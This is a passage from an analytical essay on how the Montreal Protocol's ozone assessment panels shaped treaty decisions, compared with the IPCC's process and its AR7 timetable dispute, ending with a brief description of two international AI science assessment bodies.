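Under a consensus rule, one member's objection can change the wording of a report. An expert from a hot country can point out that a test at 35°C is weak evidence of how a machine will perform when it has to work at 50°C, but the objection won't provide the missing measurements. In July 2026 Bahrain asked how a common type of large air conditioning system performs in very hot countries. The refrigeration committee replied that it had no evidence, although it had members from Egypt, Jordan and Lebanon.

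The task force that studied the Multilateral Fund's needs for 2027–2029 included consultants from Grenada and Uganda, and its report had a chapter on the special needs of countries that use very little of the controlled chemicals. These countries have few factories to convert, but they still have to pay for training and for an office to run the programme. Cook Islands and Samoa welcomed the chapter. It is unclear whether the consultants were responsible for it, because small countries were also pressing the issue as parties to the Protocol.

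Cuba then proposed that the Fund's Executive Committee consider the chapter's conclusions when it reviews its cost guidelines in 2028. Grenada, Bahrain and Lesotho supported this. The European Union, Canada and the United States objected to using the report to make requests of the committee, and the parties closed the item without a decision. The parties requested a higher funding scenario for these countries, but the final settlement was still far below the May estimates.

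Developing-country experts therefore seem to have some influence over what TEAP examines and much less over what the parties do with its findings, but the evidence is thin. Comparing successive drafts to see whose comments changed the text would be a better test, but TEAP's rules make this difficult for anyone outside the panel.

### Replacing the volunteers

TEAP considers finding and keeping volunteers at least as hard as organising its committees. Retirements have left the foams committee short of experts on producing blowing agents, the gases that make foam expand. The fire suppression committee has been looking for a co-chair from an Article 5 party whose time and travel somebody will support.

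Terms for about half of the 136 committee seats also end on 31 December 2026, the deadline for the full assessment. They include the terms of 39 of the refrigeration committee's 42 members. The terms of all six of TEAP's senior experts, who provide skills that the co-chairs lack, end on the same day. Many of these people may stay, but TEAP told delegates in July that some would probably leave after finishing the assessment. The 2026 matrix might have been a good place to start looking for successors, but the refrigeration committee did not list any needed expertise in it.

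One way to find new experts is through task forces, where newcomers can learn how TEAP works and TEAP can judge whether they would suit a permanent seat. Senegal asked in July for mentoring, regular renewal of the membership and more experts from African countries. Saudi Arabia wanted any change to preserve technical expertise and the representation of Article 5 parties, including those with very hot climates.

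By then the parties had been discussing TEAP's organisation on and off since 2010. The terms of reference call for about 20 members and two co-chairs on each committee, but the refrigeration committee and the medical and chemicals committee had each grown to about 40 members. The latter was formed by a merger that took effect in 2016, after most of the work on CFC inhalers had ended. TEAP wanted to keep it as one committee, with a fourth co-chair and two formal subcommittees, one for medical uses and aerosols and one for chemicals. The United Kingdom and the European Union favoured two separate committees. TEAP argued for a single committee because inhaler makers are changing propellants, so the doctors and drug manufacturers need to work with people who know how the gases are produced.

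TEAP had asked the committees whether they should change, and none proposed shrinking soon. When the United States raised the matter, TEAP conceded that asking them might have introduced bias. Few groups of experts are likely to recommend shrinking their own group, although the committees know their workload better than anyone else.

The MOP decided in November to restructure the medical and chemicals committee, but the Ozone Secretariat's summary of the decision does not specify which design the parties chose. The move to reports every two years suits the methyl bromide committee fairly well, now that critical-use nominations have stopped. The foams committee will follow the same schedule, and had suggested that it might eventually meet in person only every other year.

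The parties agreed to hold some technical meetings in person less often, which will save travel money. But TEAP had warned in May that consensus depends on trust, and that new members in particular find it hard to build trust online. The committees may now have to add many new members while meeting in person less often.

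## How far the assessments shaped treaty decisions

A sound report can still have no effect on the treaty, and one way to check is to compare what the panels had found before each major decision with what the parties then adopted. In 1999, Albritton and Kuijpers, who had both co-chaired panels, listed the findings and decisions of each period together. Their lists suggest steady progress from findings to decisions, but the progress is less even when the decisions are separated by chemical.

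The table's findings for 1990 and 1992 come from UNEP's *Synthesis Report* (1989), UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Ozone Scientific Assessment Panel* (1991), and a briefing by Robert Watson in UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992). The dates are for developed countries unless the row names Article 5 parties.

| Decision | What the panels had found | What the parties adopted | Comparison |
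|---|---|---|---|
| London 1990, CFCs | A cut of at least 95% was feasible by 2000 | Phase-out by 2000 | Slightly further |
| London 1990, methyl chloroform | A cut of at least 90% was feasible by 2000 | 70% cut by 2000, phase-out by 2005 | Fell short |
| London 1990, halons | No agreed date, though most experts thought 2005 was feasible | Phase-out by 2000, except for essential uses | Further |
| Copenhagen 1992, CFCs and methyl chloroform | Phase-out was feasible between 1995 and 1997 | Phase-out by 1996 | Matched |
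| Copenhagen 1992, halons | Production could end by 1995 or earlier | Phase-out by 1994 | Matched |
| Copenhagen 1992, methyl bromide | Users could reduce emissions significantly | Freeze | Fell short |
| Vienna 1995, HCFCs in Article 5 parties | Costs of schedules starting between 2000 and 2011 | Freeze in 2016, phase-out by 2040 | Fell short |
| Montreal 2007, HCFCs in Article 5 parties | A faster phase-out would help ozone and the climate | Freeze in 2013, phase-out by 2030 | Took up the option |
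| Kigali 2016, HFCs | Costs and benefits of four proposed schedules | A compromise between them | Within the range |

The panels did not recommend dates, so "further" means only that the parties set a tighter limit than the experts had agreed was feasible.

### London, 1990

Two years after governments agreed to halve CFC use, the scientific panel explained why this was not enough. The ozone hole had appeared when the atmosphere contained 1.5–2 parts per billion of chlorine. By 1989 it contained about 3, and even if every country obeyed the treaty, the amount would at least double during the next century.

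A rough calculation for CFC-12 shows why. If emissions stay constant, the amount of a gas in the air eventually levels off at the yearly emissions multiplied by the lifetime. In the late 1980s the world released roughly 450,000 tonnes of CFC-12 a year, and the gas lasts 102 years:

450,000 × 102 ≈ 46 million tonnes

That is about 2,100 parts per trillion, compared with about 450 in the air at the time. If emissions had been halved, the concentration would still have risen to more than 1,000. Just keeping it at 450 would have required a cut of almost 80%. To close the ozone hole, governments had to bring the total down, which in practice meant ending production.

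The technology panel found that a 95% cut in CFC use was feasible by 2000. Most of the remaining 5% would go to refrigerators and car air conditioners already in use. The panel called a cut feasible if substitutes or other processes could replace the chemical without substantially affecting the product's performance and reliability. The economic panel expected the first 50% cut to cost little or nothing overall. These estimates assumed that HCFCs and HFCs, which companies were still testing for toxicity, would prove acceptable and take up to 40% of the CFC market.

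Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, turned these findings into proposals when governments met in Nairobi in August 1989 to review the reports. According to UNEP's *Final Report* (1989), he proposed ending CFC production by the end of the century. Consumption would fall by 95%, the panel's own figure, by the same date and end by 2005.

But in May 1989, before the panels had finished their reports, many governments had already declared in Helsinki that they would phase out CFCs by 2000, and several delegations in Nairobi cited that declaration. The reports probably helped to make the target credible, but they came too late to be its original source, although early drafts may have encouraged it.

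Some governments also had their own evidence. Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, shows that in November 1989 Britain expected to halve its CFC consumption by the end of that year, a decade ahead of the treaty. A separate report, described in Hansard (1990), found that Britain could eliminate nearly all its CFC consumption by 1997.

Money mattered more to developing countries than the technical findings did. In Nairobi, some delegations objected to the economic report because only two experts from developing countries had worked on it. They argued that substitutes might be technically feasible but could not compete with cheaper CFCs unless governments restricted CFCs. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that they pressed for funding and access to technology in London. At the same meeting, the parties agreed to set up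 the Multilateral Fund, initially on an interim basis.

The parties were less ambitious about methyl chloroform, a solvent used by thousands of small firms. The panel thought a 90% cut by 2000 was feasible, but the European Community went to London proposing only 50% (Hansard (1990)), and the parties compromised on 70%. They went further on halons than the experts had agreed to. Some experts had thought it premature to set any timetable without substitutes, but the parties could set an early date because they allowed exemptions for essential uses.

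### Copenhagen and Vienna

The 1991 synthesis gave the parties five options for tightening the London limits. The panels compared them by the excess of chlorine above 3 parts per billion, added up over time. Under the London limits, the total would be 31.4 part-per-billion-years. Phasing out CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride three years earlier would reduce it to 20.7. An earlier end to methyl chloroform and tighter limits on HCFCs would bring it down to 14.9, and cutting the grace period for developing countries from ten years to five would bring it to 13.8.

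In Copenhagen the parties adopted something close to the fourth option. They moved the phase-out date for CFCs to 1996 and for halons to 1994. They also capped each country's HCFC consumption at its 1989 level plus 3.1% of its 1989 CFC consumption (Hansard, 1992). A British government paper, *Summary of Revisions to the Montreal Protocol* (1993), shows the cap falling in steps to 0.5% of its original level by 2020.

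The panels had said that developing countries could finish their phase-outs within five to eight years of developed countries, and more cheaply than if they took the full ten-year grace period. The parties nevertheless kept the grace period, and in Vienna in 1995 they set the developing countries' dates at ten years after the old London schedule. For CFCs that meant 2010, so the gap between the two groups grew to 14 years.

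The parties also moved slowly on methyl bromide. The 1991 synthesis estimated that reducing it by 10% could help as much as bringing the CFC phase-out forward by three years. However, the technology panel had not yet studied the alternatives in detail, and the parties agreed only to a freeze. By 1995 the SAP had estimated that ending emissions by 2001 would avoid 13% of the ozone loss expected over the next 50 years. The parties chose a phase-out date of 2010 for developed countries, and two years later brought it forward to 2005.

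UNEP's *Report of the 7th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1995) lists TEAP's cost estimates for several control schedules for Article 5 parties. TEAP estimated that a freeze on methyl bromide from 1998 would cost between $9.5 million and $78.5 million. The parties set the freeze for 2002, at average 1995–1998 consumption (UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). TEAP's latest schedule for HCFCs began with a freeze in 2011 and would cost an estimated $80–160 million. The parties chose a 2016 freeze, which allowed developing countries to expand their use of HCFCs for another twenty years, and required no further cuts until the phase-out in 2040.

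### The 2007 decision on HCFCs

In its 2006 assessment, the Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP) estimated that chlorine and bromine at middle latitudes would return to their 1980 level in 2049, five years later than it had estimated in 2002, partly because it expected higher emissions of HCFC-22. It listed an early end to HCFC production among the few remaining ways to speed up recovery.

Cutting 500,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 would avoid 27,500 ODP tonnes, based on the ozone depletion potential assigned by the treaty, which is a modest benefit for the ozone layer. But each tonne of HCFC-22 also causes about as much warming over a century as 1,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the same cut would be equivalent to avoiding about 900 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

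In March 2007 Guus Velders and four colleagues published a calculation that drew attention to the Montreal Protocol's climate benefit. They estimated that by 2010 the protocol would be preventing emissions equivalent to about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, five to six times the target for the first period of the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty then in force. Velders and his co-author John Daniel had led a chapter of the SAP's 2006 report, and another co-author, Stephen Andersen, was a co-chair of TEAP.

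The published paper came too late to have prompted most of the proposals for a faster HCFC phase-out. The treaty requires the Secretariat to send out proposals for adjustments at least six months before a meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). The parties met in September 2007, so the nine countries that proposed the change had to do so by about the middle of March. The US government, one of the nine, could have known the results earlier because Andersen worked for the EPA. TEAP's own report on a faster phase-out appeared only in August. Both documents are more likely to have helped persuade other governments during the spring and summer.

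Developed countries agreed to cut HCFCs by 75% instead of 65% by 2010. Article 5 parties accepted a freeze in 2013, cuts from 2015 and a phase-out in 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment. In return, the parties promised stable and sufficient funding.

There were also other motives for the decision. The US government had rejected the Kyoto Protocol and could present the decision as an achievement on climate. Companies that made HFCs could expect to sell more of them. The climate benefit depended on what replaced HCFC-22. R-410A, the HFC blend that many makers of air conditioners adopted, causes slightly more warming per tonne than HCFC-22, so switching to it could cancel much of the gain. The parties told the Multilateral Fund to favour substitutes with less effect on the climate, but did not limit HFCs.

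*How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery* credits policymakers who listened to science, together with citizens and corporate leaders. Andersen, Rockström, Velders and their co-authors know how the scientific case was made, but they also have a reason to think it worked.

### From forecasts to Kigali

Limits on HFCs took much longer. Small island states and then the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed them in 2009, the same year that Velders, Andersen and others projected rapid growth in emissions. India, China and several Gulf states resisted for years, partly because HFCs do not harm ozone and partly because of the cost. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), HFC consumption was growing by 10–15% a year by 2016.

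From 2014, TEAP's task forces examined which alternatives to HFCs were available, including for very hot countries, and how different phase-down schedules would affect demand and cost. In September 2016, TEAP compared the four proposals then under discussion. It estimated that India's, which would have started latest, would cost the most in developing countries and achieve about a third of the climate benefit of the North American proposal, because many more factories would have adopted HFCs before the limits began.

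The parties settled between these positions. Most developing countries had to freeze HFCs in 2024 and must cut them by 80% by 2045. India, Pakistan and several hot countries in the Middle East have until 2028 to freeze them and until 2047 to cut them by 85%. The Secretariat expects the amendment to prevent emissions equivalent to over 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050.

TEAP probably helped the parties design this compromise, since it had shown what a delay would cost and where the alternatives were weak. The panels are harder to credit with the decision to act at all, because scientists had made the basic case by 2009 and resistance began to weaken only after the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2013 to work together on HFCs.

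### Four explanations

The political scientist Peter Haas argued in 1992 that an "epistemic community" drove the ozone treaty. He meant a network of experts who agreed on the cause of a problem, standards of evidence and a policy goal. They gained influence by taking posts in governments and UNEP, or by persuading the people who held those posts.

The records offer some striking support for this. Victor Buxton of Canada co-chaired the technology panel and then chaired the Nairobi session at which governments reviewed its report. Steve Lee-Bapty of Britain co-chaired TEAP for the 1991 assessment and was co-chairing the OEWG by the Copenhagen meeting. Watson told delegates in Copenhagen that measures like those Tolba had proposed would halve future ozone depletion, which comes close to endorsing them. But governments may have put these people forward because they already wanted stronger controls,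 in which case policy partly created the network.

Karen Litfin, another political scientist, doubted that scientists with a shared view simply persuaded governments. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994) she emphasised "knowledge brokers", who select uncertain findings and present them in a form that suits a policy. The 1989 synthesis's emphasis on chlorine fits her account well. The synthesis forecast that, under the 1987 limits, ozone would fall by 0–4% in the tropics and 4–12% at high latitudes by about 2050. Those figures were not much more alarming than the forecasts of 1985. But the evidence pointed to a complete phase-out when it was expressed as a chlorine level that governments had to restore.

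There was also a good scientific reason to use chlorine, because the ozone models still left out the polar chemistry. Delegates seem to have understood that presentation mattered. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) had a chapter called "Options", but the version that governments adopted had "example scenarios" in an appendix, with a note that they did not come directly from the panels' reports.

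Edward Parson gives more weight to the technology panel, which he thinks changed governments' view of what was possible. Methyl chloroform is probably his best example. The parties had agreed in London to phase it out by 2005. In 1991 the panel found that developed countries could virtually eliminate it by 1996, and a year later the parties adopted that date.

Either the technical findings or the worsening news about ozone could have led to the decision. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported the technical findings less than a month after scientists had announced that ozone was thinning over the United States and Europe in spring and summer. Down To Earth's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* (1992) attributed the earlier dates to alarming data on ozone. Methyl chloroform also breaks down within a few years, so banning it would help the ozone layer quickly.

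Interest-based accounts start with what controls would cost each country and who would profit. Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta argued in 1994 that governments push for strict rules when their countries are vulnerable to the damage and can reduce it cheaply. Britain's change of position fits this argument, since it pressed others to halve CFCs after doing so itself. DuPont patented a process for making HFC-134a in 1980 and applied for more than 20 patents on CFC substitutes around the time of the Montreal negotiations, according to Dialogue Earth. Other accounts emphasise the US government, which pressed for controls earlier than most of Europe, and the large US market, which foreign producers wanted to keep.

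Commercial interests explain some of the differences in how the parties treated different chemicals. The parties acted quickly on CFCs, for which large companies had substitutes to sell, and allowed decades more for the HCFCs that would replace them. Commercial interests explain the treatment of halons less well, because in 1990 nobody had an equivalent product to sell. They also influenced the decisions through the assessments themselves. The 1991 synthesis noted that companies would make new HCFCs only if they could recover the cost of their plants, and took this into account in discussing how long HCFCs should remain in use.

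### Where advice had little effect

Methyl bromide did not follow the same path as methyl chloroform, which suggests that expert findings alone were not enough to move the parties. By 1997 the panels had identified alternatives for most uses outside quarantine and pre-shipment, yet American growers still obtained a large exemption when the 2005 deadline came. Farmers were well organised, and the alternatives were harder to judge than those for solvents. Both factors may have contributed.

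The parties have also set no limits on quarantine uses and feedstocks, and in 2026 they agreed on far less money for the Multilateral Fund than TEAP had estimated. These cases suggest that a finding has the most effect when influential governments already want to act and need to know how far they can go. It has less effect when acting on it would impose a new cost on a group that can block the decision.

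Evidence from inside governments would test Parson's explanation better. If negotiating instructions from early 1989 already specified a phase-out by 2000, and did not change after the technology panel reported, his explanation would look weaker for the London decisions. If ministries had rejected that date as impractical and then cited the panel when they accepted it, his explanation would look much stronger. Company records could show whether DuPont and its competitors decided to invest in substitutes before or after they saw the panels' drafts.

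Comparing countries would also help. All governments received the same reports, so the reports alone can't explain why their positions differed. Haas would expect stricter positions where members of the expert network held senior posts, even if controls were expensive. An explanation based on interests would predict stricter positions where controls were cheap or domestic companies had substitutes to sell. Countries with influential experts and high costs would be the most informative, because the two explanations predict different positions there.

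## Comparison with the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research on climate change for 195 member governments. WMO and UNEP founded it in 1988, the same year UNEP began to set up the ozone panels. Some of the same people have led both. Robert Watson, who ran the early ozone assessments, chaired the IPCC from 1997 to 2002.

CFC production has almost ended, while carbon dioxide emissions are higher than in 1988. This contrast is weak evidence about the quality of the advice, because the two problems are so different. A fair comparison must judge the assessments independently of whether governments solved the problem.

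### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Researchers who study how science reaches decision makers often use three measures, which are salience, credibility and legitimacy. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) defines them, and the group's better-known article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), makes the same case in brief.

- Salience is relevance to a choice that the user actually faces, at the time when the user faces it.
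- Credibility is the user's belief that the information meets scientific and technical standards.
- Legitimacy is the user's belief that the process was fair and took account of the people it affects.

Credibility, salience and legitimacy are all judgments by users, so a report can be credible in one country and not in another. Cash and colleagues think users will ignore a report that scores too low on any one of these, however well it does on the other two. The parties to the UN's biodiversity treaty largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s because it did not address the questions they were dealing with. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries objected that few scientists from those countries were involved.

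Improving an assessment's relevance, credibility or fairness can weaken one of the others. If officials help choose the questions, the answers will probably be more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics influenced the science. Excluding officials has the opposite effects. Admitting more groups makes the process fairer but can shift the subject away from what the original user needed. The three qualities don't always conflict, though. A scientist from a developing country may bring missing evidence, ask a more relevant question and make the process fairer.

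The scheme is hard to test because nobody can measure a threshold, and readers may assume that any report governments ignored lacked one of the three qualities. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, describe their case studies as a way to explore propositions, not to test hypotheses. They also call the three qualities necessary but not sufficient for influence. Dates, rules and recorded objections are a safer basis for judging the two systems than what governments later did.

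### How governments control an IPCC report

Governments are involved at almost every stage of an IPCC report. They elect the bureau, the group of scientists who lead the work, and approve an outline drafted by experts. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the bureau chooses from the nominees. The authors work without pay.

The IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* sets out three stages of review. Experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments alone on the final draft of the summary for policymakers. Delegates and authors then meet, usually for about a week, and go through the summary line by line until no government objects. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters.

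Governments "accept" the chapters themselves, which run to thousands of pages, without negotiating them. The IPCC (2018) defines acceptance as meaning that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced, although nobody has agreed it line by line.

*Politics of approval*, a study of these negotiations, treats the approval meeting as governments' last chance to influence the text, after the election of the bureau, the outline, the nominations and the reviews. The final draft of the summary often reaches delegates only a day or even an hour before the meeting opens. Such short notice is much harder for a delegation of one than for a ministry with twenty climate specialists.

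### The dispute over the timetable

The IPCC is working on its seventh assessment, AR7, which consists of three main reports. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers ways to cut emissions. The bureau selected the authors in August 2025 and drafting is under way, but governments have not agreed when the reports should appear. Their meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was the sixth in a row to end without agreement on the schedule.

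The argument is about the global stocktake, a review of collective progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. The technical phase of the next stocktake ends in June 2028, and the stocktake concludes at the COP33 climate summit late that year. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options that were left when the October meeting was suspended.

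| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Even the fastest of these options would deliver two of the three reports after the technical phase had ended. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed finishing all three by April 2028, but that option was not on the final list.

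Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all the reports in 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, according to Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*. They say a longer schedule would make the science more rigorous and let more countries take part. At the October meeting, India said it was concerned about the participation of scientists from developing countries. Saudi Arabia and Russia depend partly on oil and gas exports and may have other reasons to prefer a late report on cutting emissions, but these exports would not explain Kenya's position.

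Both camps claim to be defending fairness. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) noted that governments on each side had cited the need to include more authors and officials from developing countries. A Pacific island envoy quoted in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) called the delay a "travesty" because the islands need the science to save lives. It is therefore hard to say that going slower would make the IPCC more legitimate overall.

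The October meeting also failed to agree a budget, which threatened to stop the work at the end of the year. Governments met again online in December and settled the budget for 2027, but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned in April that governments had to decide before the end of 2026 for all three reports to appear by the end of 2028. If he was right, the side that wanted delay has already won most of what it asked for. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, called the IPCC's upbeat press release "misleading" because the work would continue under very difficult conditions.

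### The two systems side by side

| | Ozone panels | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks the questions | The parties list topics for each panel and can send TEAP a single question in any year | Governments approve the outline of each report, and treaty bodies can invite a special report |
| Time to an answer | Under a year for most TEAP requests, about three years for a full assessment | Two and a half to three years for a special report, longer for a full cycle |
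| Who approves the text | The experts | Governments, line by line for the summary |
| Outside review | Routine for the SAP and the EEAP, limited for TEAP | Open to experts and governments, with the comments published |
| Industry | Full members of TEAP's committees | Some authors and reviewers |
| Developing countries | Almost half of TEAP, few on the SAP | About half of AR7's authors, and a say for every government |
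| Technical advice | Amounts, dates and named technologies, sometimes for one country | Mostly ranges for the world, a region or a sector |

The ozone panels' clearest advantage over the IPCC is salience, and much of it comes from the deadlines that the treaty and its parties set. The climate treaty does not set deadlines for the IPCC in this way. Clark and colleagues point out that the IPCC became the treaty's main source of information without a formal tie to it. Bomzan recounts that in 2017 governments were already discussing the mismatch between the IPCC's cycle of about seven years and the five-year stocktake. They considered a five-year cycle, a ten-year cycle with an update in the middle, and special reports for each stocktake. The group that studied these options could not agree on one.

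TEAP also answers single questions faster than the IPCC. It answered one about the by-product HFC-23 in ten months. In December 2015, the climate treaty's parties invited the IPCC to produce a special report on 1.5°C of warming, which it published in October 2018. This comparison favours TEAP, because a question about one by-product is much smaller than one about the whole climate.

Their technical advice differs even more. In 2022 Working Group III found that measures costing up to $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide could cut global emissions by at least half of their 2019 level by 2030. That helps a government set a national target, but not decide whether a particular steelworks can switch to hydrogen. TEAP, by contrast, could tell the parties that Argentina's tomato growers needed 47.7 tonnes of methyl bromide. It can be this precise partly because of its members' experience and partly because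 the treaty regulates individual chemicals and grants exemptions by the tonne, whereas no climate decision calls for such a figure.

The IPCC is more credible than TEAP and about as credible as the SAP. Anyone can read reviewers' comments on an IPCC draft and the authors' replies. TEAP's 1998 assessment involved 230 experts from 46 countries but was reviewed only internally, according to *Assessment Panels of the Montreal Protocol*, a 2000 profile by UN System-Wide Earthwatch. Outsiders still cannot see TEAP's drafts, although its members from companies give them more reason to check. In their 2012 decision on TEAP's conflict-of-interest rules, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the parties noted that the IPCC already had a conflict-of-interest committee, but they gave TEAP only an advisory body of diplomats.

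The IPCC has fewer company employees among its authors than TEAP, but commercial interests can still influence it through governments. A government that depends on oil revenue can argue over the wording of the summary, which a company cannot do. On TEAP, an engineer's employer is at least named in a public declaration.

The record on legitimacy is more mixed than either body's supporters suggest. Some delegations complained as early as 1989 about the shortage of developing-country economists, and in 1995 the parties adopted a decision on getting more Article 5 experts onto TEAP. That decision is hard to reconcile with the Ozone Secretariat's claim, repeated in the Earthwatch profile, that the parties did not mind unbalanced representation because they wanted experts. The Secretariat also claimed that no meeting had ever disputed the panels' technical consensus.

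The IPCC gives governments a share in the wording of its summaries, which the ozone panels don't. A government that has approved a sentence should find it harder to dispute later. The decision that closed the first stocktake in 2023 is some evidence for this, since it repeated the IPCC's finding that keeping warming to 1.5°C requires a 43% cut in emissions by 2030. But approval does not bind anyone. In December 2018 Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait stopped a climate summit from "welcoming" the special report on 1.5°C, two months after governments had approved its summary line by line.

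The price of that shared ownership is that governments also control the calendar. The timetable dispute is a good example of the trade-off that Cash and colleagues describe, because the rule that makes the IPCC's process fair to every government also allows a minority to hold up a report until after the decision it was meant to inform. (It would be just as true to say that the rule protects poorer countries from a schedule they can't keep up with.)

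### The joint report of 2005

The two systems have worked together several times. The IPCC and the SAP produced a report on aviation in 1999, and in the same year the IPCC and TEAP held an expert meeting on limiting HFCs. Their largest joint product was *Safeguarding the Ozone Layer and the Global Climate System* (2005), by the IPCC and TEAP.

HFCs were replacing CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, while the Kyoto Protocol was meant to limit them. In late 2002 the parties to the ozone and climate treaties asked for a report on the alternatives. The IPCC agreed to prepare it in February 2003, according to GISPRI, a Japanese research institute. The steering committee consisted of three IPCC co-chairs and three TEAP experts (IPCC submission to the UNFCCC, 2003).

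TEAP's influence is visible in the structure of IPCC/TEAP, which has separate chapters on refrigeration, air conditioning, fire protection and other uses, much like TEAP's committees. Its contributors include people from 3M, the US Environmental Protection Agency, the Multilateral Fund and the University of São Paulo. One of the editors, José Pons, was a TEAP co-chair who worked for the Venezuelan company Spray Quimica.

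The IPCC/TEAP special report followed the IPCC's procedure. Experts and governments reviewed the second draft in the autumn of 2004, and the Climate Change Science Program Office (2004), which collected the American comments, stated that the review would follow IPCC rules. Governments approved the summary in detail and accepted the chapters. The summary came out on 11 April 2005, according to the IIR's *IPCC/TEAP Special Report* (2005), almost two and a half years after the request.

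The main practical finding was that better containment, recovery and destruction of the gases could avoid emissions equivalent to about 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2015. Much of this reduction would come from gas already inside old equipment, which neither treaty limited.

Under the ozone treaty, TEAP followed up with a supplement on what the findings meant for the ozone layer, and the Secretariat held a workshop that produced a list of possible measures, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. In 2006 the parties asked TEAP to examine those measures, which it did in a report published in August 2007, a month before the parties sped up the HCFC phase-out. The climate treaty had no standing committees for each sector to do this kind of follow-up.

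The episode is a useful test of panel design because TEAP's experts worked under the IPCC's rules. People from companies contributed even though outsiders reviewed the report, so TEAP does not need closed drafting to get engineers to take part. The more open process took longer, however, and the report was less specific than TEAP's usual work. The parties needed two further TEAP reports before they had options they could negotiate over. Despite the report's wide approval, governments did not agree to phase down HFCs until 2016.

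### Whether ozone was simply the easier problem

The design of the panels may not have mattered much, since governments might have phased out CFCs on the advice of almost any competent committee. A few dozen companies made CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the total. Several were developing substitutes that they could sell for more. Consumers barely noticed the change. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supply around four-fifths of the world's energy, and some governments depend on them for most of their revenue. The ozone treaty also had binding limits that governments could tighten within a year of a new finding.

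Research on other assessments gives this objection some support. Clark and colleagues summarise a study by Stacy VanDeveer, who found that reports on acid rain gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe mainly because the political setting changed, not because the reports did. Wendy Torrance reached a similar view of the 1985 climate assessment at Villach in Austria, which had far more effect than its predecessors. In the same book, however, Liliana Andonova argues that Poland and Bulgaria responded differently to assessments commissioned by the European Union and the World Bank because of how the assessors worked.

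The best reply to the sceptic comes from within the ozone treaty, where some of the circumstances are constant. The American studies of 1979 had found deep cuts in CFCs impractical, but engineers connected with the panel's committees later helped to develop and spread the cleaning methods that replaced CFC-113. The problem was therefore easy partly because of the panel's work, although the treaty had also given companies a reason to look for substitutes.

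TEAP assessed methyl bromide under much the same rules as solvents, but for many years had far less effect on American growers than on solvent users. This supports the sceptical view that the rules alone don't explain TEAP's influence.

HFCs have been covered by both the Kyoto Protocol and the Montreal Protocol. The Kyoto Protocol included them from 1997 in a basket with carbon dioxide and four other gases or groups of gases, so a developed country could meet its target without reducing its HFC emissions. Developing countries had no targets. World consumption of HFCs was still growing fast when the parties to the Montreal Protocol gave them their own limits in 2016. Few companies produced HFCs under either treaty, so the number of producers cannot explain the difference. The explanation could be the Montreal Protocol's separate limits and its fund, TEAP's advice, or the better substitutes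 available by 2016, but the HFC case alone is not enough to separate these.

The comparison therefore can't show that a panel like TEAP would have cut carbon dioxide emissions. It better supports a narrower conclusion about timing. Although some governments resisted limits on HFCs for years, TEAP delivered its reports on the proposed schedules for those limits before the parties negotiated in Kigali, because no government had to approve the text or vote again on the date. The stakes were lower than in climate policy, and a determined government might have found another way to obstruct the work. But opponents of the HFC limits had to argue against findings that negotiators already had, whereas governments that want a later AR7 can delay the findings themselves.

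## What the panels suggest for scientific assessment of AI

Two international bodies assess the science of AI for governments. In both, the experts decide the final text, which makes them more like the ozone panels than the IPCC. Unlike the ozone panels, neither body advises the parties to a treaty that imposes limits.

### Two bodies that assess AI

The *International AI Safety Report* began at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments asked for a shared account of the evidence on general-purpose AI. The UK government commissioned the report, and its secretariat is in the UK AI Security Institute, according to IISD. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. According to the second edition (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), the experts had full discretion over the content.

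The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 seats, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Assembly approved the Secretary-General's proposed list in February 2026. No country may have more than two members. The members, whose terms run until February 2029, elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

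| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Synthesise the evidence on general-purpose AI, without endorsing policies | Assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, without prescribing policy |
| Experts | Over 100 contributors, plus advisers from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU | 40 members with three-year terms |
| Protection of independence | Advisers give technical feedback only | Members serve as individuals and disclose financial, professional and personal interests |
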